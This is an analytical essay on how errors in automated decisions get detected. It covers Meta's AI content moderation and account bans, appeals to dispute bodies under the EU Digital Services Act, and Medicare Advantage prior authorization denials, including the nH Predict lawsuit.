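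Individual tests produced larger gains. One system found more than twice as many posts offering adult sexual services as the reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier systems covered about 80 languages. People who post in languages that few reviewers could read may get competent review for the first time, even though the new systems are imperfect.

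The published enforcement figures for the first half of 2026 fit Meta's account. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, compared with "more than" 90% and 87% in the third quarter of 2025. The share of Facebook views that went to adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in two quarters, and Meta credits LLMs with the drop. Both measures come from samples, so they do not depend on user complaints. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of removed posts to measure precision. Sometimes two people check the same post, and a third settles any disagreement.

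Meta says that AI reduced user reports about impostors of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. Most likely, the AI removed the impostors before users saw them. But reports would also fall if reporting became harder, so checking a sample of accounts for impostors would give better evidence.

### What a lower average leaves open

Meta reported the 13% as a single average, without saying which languages or how many posts it covers, or who decided which answers were correct. An average can improve while results get much worse for a small group of users. In this invented example, reviewers make mistakes in 10% of posts in every language, while the model makes fewer mistakes in the common languages and many more in the rare ones.

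| | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | Model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common languages | 9,500 | 950 (10%) | 760 (8%) |
| Rare languages | 500 | 50 (10%) | 110 (22%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

Total mistakes fall by 13%, although users of the rare languages suffer more than twice as many. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether its models have this problem, but employees said in November that the AI was particularly bad at nuance in languages other than English. Meta could settle this by publishing the results for each language. The Oversight Board's co-chairs made a similar request soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to share test results that show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer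 wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material.

Measurements also depend on how reviewers label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the estimated share of Instagram views that went to adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed this apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected their labelling. A test that compares a model with reviewers is less vulnerable to such changes, because the same labels apply to both, but it favours whichever of the two tends to label content as the labellers do.

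The Decoder reports that Meta's models learn from reviewers' past decisions. If experienced reviewers also supply the answers used to test the models, a model that repeats a mistake they have consistently made will be scored as correct. This could have happened with the guidance on Abdullah Öcalan that Meta misplaced. Labellers who had never seen it would have marked the wrongful removal of a post about his imprisonment as correct. Only somebody who knew the rule, or a user who insisted the post was allowed, could have exposed the error.

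Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure how much harmful content people see, and said in March that its next reports would reflect this. The fall in nudity on Facebook appeared in the following report, so some of it may be due to the new method. If similar models remove posts and check the samples used for measurement, they may miss the same violations. Meta could test for this by having people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answer.

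A test set cannot include a situation that has not yet arisen. Suppose a health ministry issues a new vaccination card, and a model starts to mistake photographs of it for forged documents. If the platform removes 100 million posts a quarter and this error causes one in 10,000 of those removals, 10,000 posts are wrongly removed. A random sample of 5,000 removals would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them. At 91% precision, the sample would also contain about 450 other mistakes, so nobody would have much reason to notice a single vaccination card.

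Appeals could reveal the fault much more easily. If 3% of the 10,000 owners appealed, as YouTube's creators did in 2020, the platform would receive 300 appeals with much the same explanation. Complaints are better than a random audit at exposing a rare fault with a single cause, though an audit gives a better estimate of the overall error rate. An LLM that reads all the appeals together might find the pattern sooner than 50 reviewers who each see six of them. This helps only if users can explain what happened and the result reaches somebody at the company who can change the model.

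Monitoring catches some faults. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called a very brief period. A fault that large stands out in daily figures, but if the doubling lasted three days, it would raise the quarterly average by only about 3%.

### Users and employees who could not reach anyone

Precision describes posts and other content, but many of the angriest complaints in 2026 were about whole accounts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), drawing on New York Times reporting, describes Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with her husband. In March Meta flagged their accounts, which had nearly a million followers, for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed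 a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a US consumer regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the Times intervened. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned him again days later for a different reason, and then restored the account a second time.

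A spokesman replied that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the new models. A petition or a newspaper's selection of cases can't show an error rate either, since even a very accurate system would anger thousands of people on platforms this large. But Rodney's case shows that Meta's process for correcting errors failed, whichever tool imposed the ban. She knew what had gone wrong and reported it in every way she could think of, but she got her accounts back only after a journalist got involved.

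The Next Web says that software decides the appeals too, which contradicts Meta's statement that people make the final decision on account bans. Hanson's week-long wait does not show which is true, because either a person or a program could have refused her at the end of it. One user wrote on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that the appeal "feels like a second automated step", but that user could not see how Meta had reached its decision either. Meta could resolve the dispute by publishing how many of these appeals a person decides, and the overturn rates for people and for software.

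The support assistant could give users a better way to report errors, since many people would rather type a question than search for a form. Meta says that most people who gave feedback on the assistant had a positive experience. But at launch, Meta had only started to offer it to people who could not log in, in selected cases in the United States and Canada, so most of that feedback probably came from people who still had their accounts. Meta also reports in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that new account hacks fell by more than 30% in a year, and that attempts to recover hacked accounts in the United States and Canada became over 30% more likely to succeed.

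In May 2026, attackers used Meta's support chatbot to gain access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000, and The Next Web puts it at 34,000.

In November, a Meta employee told the Guardian about repeatedly trying to contact certain teams about an issue and discovering that they no longer existed, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Others spoke of "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré writes that some had only two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) says that layoffs had removed half or two-thirds. The employees also said that the AI removed legitimate posts and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected.

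Meta replied by repeating the 13% and 10% figures and saying that users could still appeal. The employees were anonymous and few, and people whose colleagues have just lost their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. Meta's tests are better evidence of accuracy than the employees' impressions, but they don't bear on the complaint about missing teams. When an employee reports a fault to a team that no longer exists, nobody traces or repairs it, even if such faults are rare.

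Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, a monthly rate about six times as high. Meta may have banned more accounts, or more of the people affected may have heard of the group, perhaps because they had given up on Meta's appeals. The counts do not show how many of the takedowns were wrong.

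### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban. Meta had asked it to review the ban of an Instagram account that had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had arrived at it.

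The victim, a journalist, noticed and reported threats that Meta had missed, but Meta did not review them promptly. She complained to Meta employees she knew, who got the account reviewed, but Meta at first removed only a post that insulted her. Meta identified the threats and banned the account only after she complained again through the same contacts. The Board warned that users without such connections would have had no recourse. This happened in 2025, before the layoffs and the new models, so Meta's older system also handled feedback poorly. In November 2026, one employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta now struggled to reach anyone who could help.

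The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, largely from people who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Some could not appeal, and others said Meta had refused their appeals within moments. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal. It had also taken the case in January, two months before Meta's announcement, so many of the comments probably concern the older tools.

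The Oversight Board drew principles for all social media companies from these comments. It said users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and companies should tell them what part automation played in the decision. The Board said an appeal achieves little if the software that imposed the ban judges the case again "with the same inputs". A written explanation would add new information. Rodney, for example, could have explained that hackers controlled her accounts when the material appeared. The Board accepted that AI could help to read such explanations, but wanted companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially when a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

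It also asked companies to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, broken down by region and language. Its list leaves out the number of appeals and the share that succeed, which would be better evidence of wrongful bans than the total number of bans.

Meta says it responds publicly to every recommendation from the Board, but this case was a pilot and included no formal recommendations. The Board expects to issue some in later account cases. For now, banned users depend mainly on Meta's own appeals process, though those in the EU can also turn to independent dispute bodies.

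## Appeals outside the platform under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, gives people in the European Union several ways to contest what a platform does with a post or an account. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* describes how a photographer in Czechia used one of them. In December 2025, the photographer asked the Centre, an independent body in Dublin, to review a picture that Facebook had removed. It showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, in line with Meta's rules. The Centre disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the picture for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

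### From a removed photograph to a dispute body

Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post has to send the user who posted it a statement of reasons. In it, the platform has to say which rule the post allegedly broke, whether automation was involved, and how the user can contest the decision. Many of the accused in Michigan missed their chance to object, which should not happen to users who read this statement.

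Article 20 lets the owner complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint shows that the removal was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's website. That wording rules out an unsupervised model rejecting complaints, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to look at the photograph. A platform could have a model propose the answers and an employee approve them by the hundred, and argue that this counts as supervision. Green's research on human oversight suggests that such an employee would catch few mistakes.

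Under Article 21, the owner can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) counted eleven such bodies, all free to the user, in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. The platform pays for the procedure even if it wins. It has to engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, therefore described the result to Tech Policy Press (2025) as an advisory decision.

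People who report a post can use the same procedure if the platform leaves it up. For example, a campaign group that reports racist comments can contest a decision to keep them. Unlike the appeals of 2020, these disputes can therefore reveal posts the platform should have removed.

### Results inside and outside the platforms

Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal procedures in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions on their own terms rather than the law, so most of the reversals probably involved those terms.

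That is a very large number of error signals, but it doesn't measure how many uncontested decisions were wrong. The platforms also review their own decisions, and a reviewer may repeat the software's mistake. An outside body can catch such mistakes, but few of them reach one. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, roughly one for every 3,400 internal complaints in an average year.

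About 12,400 of these disputes were eligible, meaning they fell within the Centre's remit and contained enough information. In nearly 3,000 cases, the Centre's staff saw the content before deciding, and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

| | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Centre disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
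| Platform left the content up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | About 12,400 | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |

The cases the Centre could examine are not typical of those it received. The Centre's staff can open a post that is still online, but only the platform can show them one it has removed. About half of the decisions they made after seeing the content therefore concerned hate speech that a platform had left up. Three campaign groups supplied more than 1,000 of the cases, and the Centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of those. Without those cases, its overall rate of disagreement would have been about 54%.

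The rate has since risen to 74% of the decisions the Centre could examine, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That report covers 43,000 disputes received between October 2025 and September 2026, a period that overlaps with the earlier one by six months. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the number of decisions the Centre examined at nearly 5,000. Scams explain little of the rise, since the rate would still be about 71% without the thousand or so cases about scams that platforms had left up. The platforms may have become less accurate, or users and campaign groups may have brought clearer cases.

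A small number of disputes isn't evidence that a platform's decisions are accurate. The Centre received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest between September 2025 and March 2026. Pinterest has fewer users than the other platforms, but the Centre also thought Pinterest could tell its users more clearly that dispute bodies exist.

### Decisions without the content

In another 7,378 cases, 72% of its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user without receiving the content from the platform. The Centre asks the platform for the relevant post and may decide in the user's favour if it doesn't arrive within 30 days. It calls these rulings default decisions, and they don't establish whether the post broke a rule.

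The overturn rate is 88% if the defaults are counted with the other rulings for users, but that figure would be badly misleading as an error rate. Even if the Centre correctly judged every post it saw, the platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of the cases it ruled on, if they were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every default case.

News reports don't always distinguish default decisions from rulings on the substance. The Centre's first figures, in October 2025, showed rulings for users in more than three-quarters of cases, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ explained that about two-thirds of these were defaults. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed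 the substance. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's success.

Defaults are most common for suspended accounts. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had received the content and made a decision in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. The 35% overturn rate in this group can't be applied to the rest, because the cases weren't a random sample. Platforms might, for example, find it easiest to supply the content when the violation was obvious. Winning by default often changed nothing for users, and every week some of them wrote to the Centre to complain.

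### Why platforms withhold content or object to the fees

AFP reported in *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) that the Centre had received no content from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the Centre had "not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data, and that YouTube had its own appeals system, according to Columbia Gorge News.

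The privacy objection has some merit. A user who brings a dispute can agree to share their own data, but a removed video may show other people who haven't agreed. The two organisations later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items. But the Centre requested more than 850 items from Google between October 2025 and September 2026 and received only two. Unless the agreement covers very little, privacy is unlikely to fully explain why it received so few.

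The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system* that platforms often cite "operational limitations" for suspended accounts. This is plausible, because Eder and colleagues write that some platforms struggle to follow a moderation decision from start to finish, which makes it hard to compile an account's history. The Centre also asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms had suspended most of these accounts for allegedly breaking account rules. A ban for running a fake account, for example, may not depend on any particular post. The explanation is still worrying, because if a platform can't find the evidence for a ban, its own employees can't check the ban either.

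The industry's main financial complaint is about who pays. Sullivan and colleagues, writing from an industry partnership's working group on these disputes, argue that the fees reward quantity instead of quality. They cite a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019, in which players of a content moderation game could take disputed decisions to an outside reviewer for a binding ruling. Complainants paid a fee large enough to matter. Only if the complaint succeeded did the platform refund that fee and pay the reviewer. The platform's decisions became more accurate under this arrangement.

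The final law dropped the binding rulings, partly because of fears of privatising the courts, and made the user's fee optional. Competition then pushed that fee to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary abolished a charge of about €10 in March 2026. If a dispute costs €100 to decide, the platform in the experiment's design pays only if it was wrong, which gives it a reason to decide correctly. In the current system, it pays either way and can save money only by making fewer decisions that people want to dispute.

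The experiment is weak evidence that the DSA's dispute bodies make platforms more accurate, because two of the conditions that produced its result are missing under the DSA. Charging users would discourage unfounded disputes, but it would also deter some people who have a good case and little money, and the platform would not learn of the errors in their cases.

### Correcting a case and correcting the system

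Restoring the Czech photograph corrected one case. If Facebook's classifier had removed it because it failed to recognise the blurring, the classifier would keep removing other photographers' similar pictures until somebody corrected it. Similarly, Australia's tribunals corrected individual Robodebt cases but not the system.

Platforms do not reliably correct even the individual cases. Eder and colleagues report that the content ended up as User Rights had recommended in 64.9% of cases, but the share was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Some platforms rejected the decisions. Others did not respond, so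 a few posts may have disappeared without the Centre's knowledge.

One of the disputes shows why removing a single post may achieve little. In March 2026, the media organisation International Media Support reported a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. By then, International Media Support had seen many similar videos. Even if TikTok had removed this one, the others would have stayed up unless TikTok searched for them or improved its detection.

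There is little evidence that outside decisions lead platforms to change their policies, classifiers or moderator training. Eder and colleagues describe how a platform could use these decisions to clarify a policy, adjust a classifier's threshold or retrain its moderators, but give no example of a platform doing so. Appeals Centre Europe's report mentions restored posts but no changes to classifiers or rules. Platforms may have made such changes without announcing them.

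The decisions often contain little that an engineer could use. Almost three-quarters of the Centre's decisions are default decisions, which include no assessment of the post. The Centre also leaves general observations about policy out of its individual rulings. In 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, the platform reversed its decision at the start of the proceedings, after reading the user's explanation. Such a reversal is the quickest result for the user, but it produces no reasoned ruling that others can study.

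Collections of cases are more informative. The Slovak group digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and others, and the Centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the disputes it could examine. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and the platforms' filters had missed them or nobody had assessed them. Hughes attributed many failures to limited language expertise and to users who replace letters with symbols or mix alphabets to evade filters. An engineer could test both explanations by running the classifier on Slovak posts with and without altered letters.

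In March 2026, the Commission and the board of national regulators invited the Centre to contribute to a report on systemic risks, and the Centre sent examples from all three groups. Hughes said regulators must decide when such patterns break the law. Regulators have more power than a dispute body because fines under the DSA can reach 6% of global revenue (RPC, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*, 2026). A platform therefore risks much more money by ignoring a finding that its filters fail in Slovak than by ignoring a ruling about one post.

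### What platforms would have to publish

Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to publish the number of disputes taken to outside bodies, their outcomes, the median time they took and the share of decisions the platform carried out. These figures describe how disputes were resolved, and although Article 15 also requires indicators of how accurate automated moderation is, a general figure would not show whether a platform had fixed a particular fault.

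Nobody can detect it from reversal rates either. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly removes 2,000 blurred photographs a month, and the platform reverses 80% of the removals that owners complain about.

| | Wrongful removals | Owners who complain | Complaints | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Platform repairs the classifier | 200 | 5% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
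| Platform hides the complaint form | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The platform would publish the same figures whether it repaired the classifier or hid the form. To show which it had done, it would have to check a random sample of removed photographs before and after the change and publish both error rates.

For each group of overturned decisions, a platform could also publish the cause, such as a classifier, a reviewer or an unclear rule, the number of similar posts it then found and corrected, and any changes it made to the system, with their dates. A dispute body could publish the share of its rulings that repeat an earlier one against the same platform on the same point. If that share stayed high after the platform accepted the first ruling, it would suggest that the platform was correcting only individual posts. Little of this would require publishing private data.

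The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, from November 2026, summarises an external study for the Commission which found that the dispute system works but needs better cooperation. The external study examined five problem areas, including the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. On 4 December, the Commission began collecting evidence for a wider evaluation of the DSA that covers internal complaints as well as dispute bodies. It aims to finish by November 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*.

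## Health insurance denials that few patients appeal

In Medicare Advantage, the private branch of the US health insurance system for older people, patients and their doctors appeal only about one in nine of their insurers' refusals. A patient in an American nursing home who contests an insurer's refusal to pay can end up owing thousands of dollars, whereas a European who contests the removal of an online post usually pays nothing, even if the appeal fails.

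Medicare is federal health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than 35 million people receive it through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under contract with the government. Nearly all of these people need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones such as chemotherapy, hospital stays and nursing-home care. The doctor or hospital sends the insurer a request, and the insurer decides before treatment whether to pay.

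Insurers deny coverage partly to avoid paying for care that patients don't need. A federal scheme that required prior authorization for certain non-emergency ambulance trips saved Medicare about $650 million in four years, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Appeals won't reveal when an insurer has approved an unnecessary nursing home stay, because neither the patient nor the nursing home has much reason to complain.

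Insurers can use algorithms at several points in deciding coverage. Software can answer simple requests immediately, and a group of insurers has promised more real-time approvals by 2027. Some models predict how much care a patient will need. A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its software let doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*).

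The national figures don't show how often any of this happens. Insurers report totals for each contract and don't break them down by type of care or by whether AI was used. A bill in Congress would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI.

### What appeals reveal about 4.1 million denials

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. In total, insurers overturned about 380,000 denials and upheld 90,000, while nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

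The share of all denials that an appeal would overturn therefore depends mostly on an unknown number. If *u* is the share of uncontested denials that an appeal would have overturned, then

share of all denials = (0.115 × 0.807) + (0.885 × *u*)

The first part is 9.3%, which is also the total if *u* is zero. If *u* is 100%, the total is 97.8%, because insurers upheld only 2.2% of all denials on appeal. Without an assumption about the uncontested denials, the total could be anywhere in between. Insurers overturn four in five of the denials that patients contest, but more than nine in ten of all denials stand, so critics and insurers can each cite a true figure in their favor.

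It would be rash to assume that *u* is near zero, since reviewers in Michigan reversed 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had contested. A more reasonable assumption is that people with a good case are at least as likely to appeal as people with a bad one. This lowers the upper limit to 80.7%. To narrow the range further, one has to say how much more likely they are to appeal. Insurers overturned 4.18 denials for every one they upheld. If patients who would win are *r* times as likely to appeal as those who would lose, the appeals exaggerate that ratio by a factor of *r*. For the share *q* of all denials that an appeal would overturn, this gives

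*q* ÷ (1 − *q*) = 4.18 ÷ *r*

| How likely patients who would win are to appeal, compared with those who would lose | Share of all denials that an appeal would overturn |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 81% |
| Twice as likely | 68% |
| 5 times | 46% |
| 10 times | 29% |
| 41 times (all who would win appeal) | 9% |

Nobody has measured *r* for these insurers, and patients' motives alone give little reason to prefer 2 to 10.

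A random audit avoids the problem. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), the inspector general of the US health department drew a stratified random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed all the files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The report found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

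That is far below the overturn rate, which was also above 80% in 2019. If appeals would have overturned only 13% of denials, patients with a winning case would have been at least 27 times as likely to appeal as the others, which seems too high. Many appeals probably succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing from the first request. In those cases, the denial may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had, but the patient still waited for care that the insurer eventually approved. The audit and the appeals therefore measure somewhat different things, and neither figure is simply the error rate.

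The audit also found that these denials occurred because some insurers had applied clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, asked for unnecessary documents, or made mistakes in manual reviews or in their software. Since 2024, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than in traditional Medicare.

A new audit could be fairly small. If reviewers checked 400 random uncontested denials from 2024 and found that 80 should be overturned, *U* would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points, and the corresponding share of all denials would be between about 24% and 30%.

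### Why the figures for 2025 look different

In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (August 2026). The denial rate is higher and the overturn rate lower than in the 2024 figures, but the two years' figures come from different sources and can't be compared as a trend.

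For 2024, KFF used the numbers of requests, denials and appeals that insurers reported to the government. For 2025, it collected percentages from the websites of six large insurers, which account for 69% of enrolment. The 12% and 67% exclude urgent requests. Because most insurers did not publish counts, KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members instead of its number of requests.

The weighting matters because insurers that require fewer requests tend to deny a larger share of them. In a hypothetical example, one insurer has 10 million members who make one request each, and it denies 13% of requests. Another has 5 million members who make three requests each, and it denies 4%. Together they deny 7.6% of requests, but an average weighted by members gives 10%. Weighting by members could also explain part of the lower overturn rate. Kaiser patients appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024,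 so their appeals hardly affected the national overturn rate that year. The 2025 average weights Kaiser's 40% overturn rate by its whole membership.

Some of the increase in denials may still be real. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, denied 12.8% of all requests in 2024 and 17% of standard ones in 2025. It denied urgent requests less often, so its overall denial rate rose by less than 4.2 percentage points.

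The 2025 figures also lack an appeal rate, which makes them less useful for finding errors. An overturn rate of 67% could come from three appeals or 300,000, and without the number of appeals nobody can calculate even the wide limits that the 2024 figures allow. A rule the government proposed in 2026 would require insurers to publish the counts.

### What nH Predict does

The best-known dispute about algorithms in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a model owned by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. For UnitedHealth's plans and some other insurers, naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility. In November 2023, relatives of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, and other patients later joined the lawsuit.

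Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) says the model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to predict how long the patient should need care. It alleges that UnitedHealth used these predictions instead of doctors' judgment to stop paying for care. Employees allegedly had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, or about five hours for a 20-day stay, and risked discipline or dismissal if they did not.

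UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson quoted by BenefitsPRO (2023) described the tool as "a guide" that helps inform families and care providers about the help a patient may need. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives a fuller account. The model estimates the patient's length of stay, likely physical improvement, risk of readmission and need for support at home. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, use these estimates to plan the discharge. They can approve further care but not deny it. If they are unsure whether the care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide by Medicare's criteria without relying on the model.

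Even if this account is accurate, the model could affect who receives a denial. Coordinators also use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, though they make the final choice. Suppose two patients are recovering equally slowly, but the model predicts 14 days for one and 25 for the other. The first may face a review, and a possible denial, more than a week earlier, even if the physician who decides the case never sees the prediction.

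Under the alleged 1% target, the model would also appear more accurate the more strictly employees followed its predictions. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home because she can't afford to stay, the records show that the model predicted her stay correctly. In Allegheny County, researchers could judge the risk scores because workers didn't have to follow them.

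A court has not yet decided which account is right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. It also covered records of the internal AI review board's oversight of the tool, and some records from as early as 2017. The judge cited a US Senate report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase is a good reason to investigate, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and its model at the same time, so we can't tell from the denial rate which was responsible.

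The order will probably not produce an error rate. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the model's source code, rules or data, and the public won't have access to the documents it does produce, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The remaining claims also concern a contract, so the plaintiffs have to show that UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. That is a different question from whether the decisions were medically right. As of September 2026, the court had not certified the case as a class action, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*.

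### Why 90% is not the model's error rate

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" and that UnitedHealth kept using it because only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explained that the 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed.

The plaintiffs make that allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it. UnitedHealth denies it and says the figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of a different market, plans sold through the Affordable Care Act's exchanges. In Medicare Advantage, between 7.5% and 12% of prior authorization denials were appealed in the years for which KFF gives figures.

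Even if both numbers were correct, they would be almost no evidence about the other denials, because so few patients appeal. Appeals would have overturned 0.18% of all denials and upheld 0.02%, so the share that would be overturned if every patient appealed could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

An error rate for the model would also have to include the predictions that did not lead to a denial. Suppose nH Predict makes 1,000 predictions, the insurer cuts short 100 stays, 10 patients appeal and 9 win. The 9 reversals are 90% of the appeals, 9% of the denials and 0.9% of the predictions. Other predictions may also have been wrong, including some that were too long and led the insurer to pay for unnecessary days.

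An overturn rate of 90% is quite plausible. According to the American Hospital Association, the inspector general reported in June 2026 that insurers had overturned 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, and 97% of those issued by naviHealth. naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves. But these figures are from 2024, and UnitedHealth says that care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023. If so, the 97% reflects naviHealth's other methods and not the model, which coordinators now use only for patients already in a facility.

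Appeals by those patients often go to an independent review organisation instead of the insurer and may turn out differently. The complaint's accounts of the first five plaintiffs include two successful appeals and at least ten unsuccessful ones. People who lose appeals have more reason to sue, so this isn't a fair sample either.

### Why patients do not appeal

Glennette Kell's case, according to the complaint, shows how a patient can win an appeal and still be discouraged from appealing again. In September 2023 she was in a nursing facility after emergency surgery, unable to walk because of pins in her leg. UnitedHealth stopped paying on the 16th. She won her appeal on the 27th, but a second denial had arrived the day before. The independent organisation that had ruled for her then decided that she no longer needed skilled nursing, and she paid about $10,000 herself. When her doctor referred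 her to a nursing facility again in November, after another operation, she went home instead because she expected another denial.

Her decision in November would not appear in appeal statistics, because there was no denial to contest. If the insurer would have wrongly refused her, there is no record of that error.

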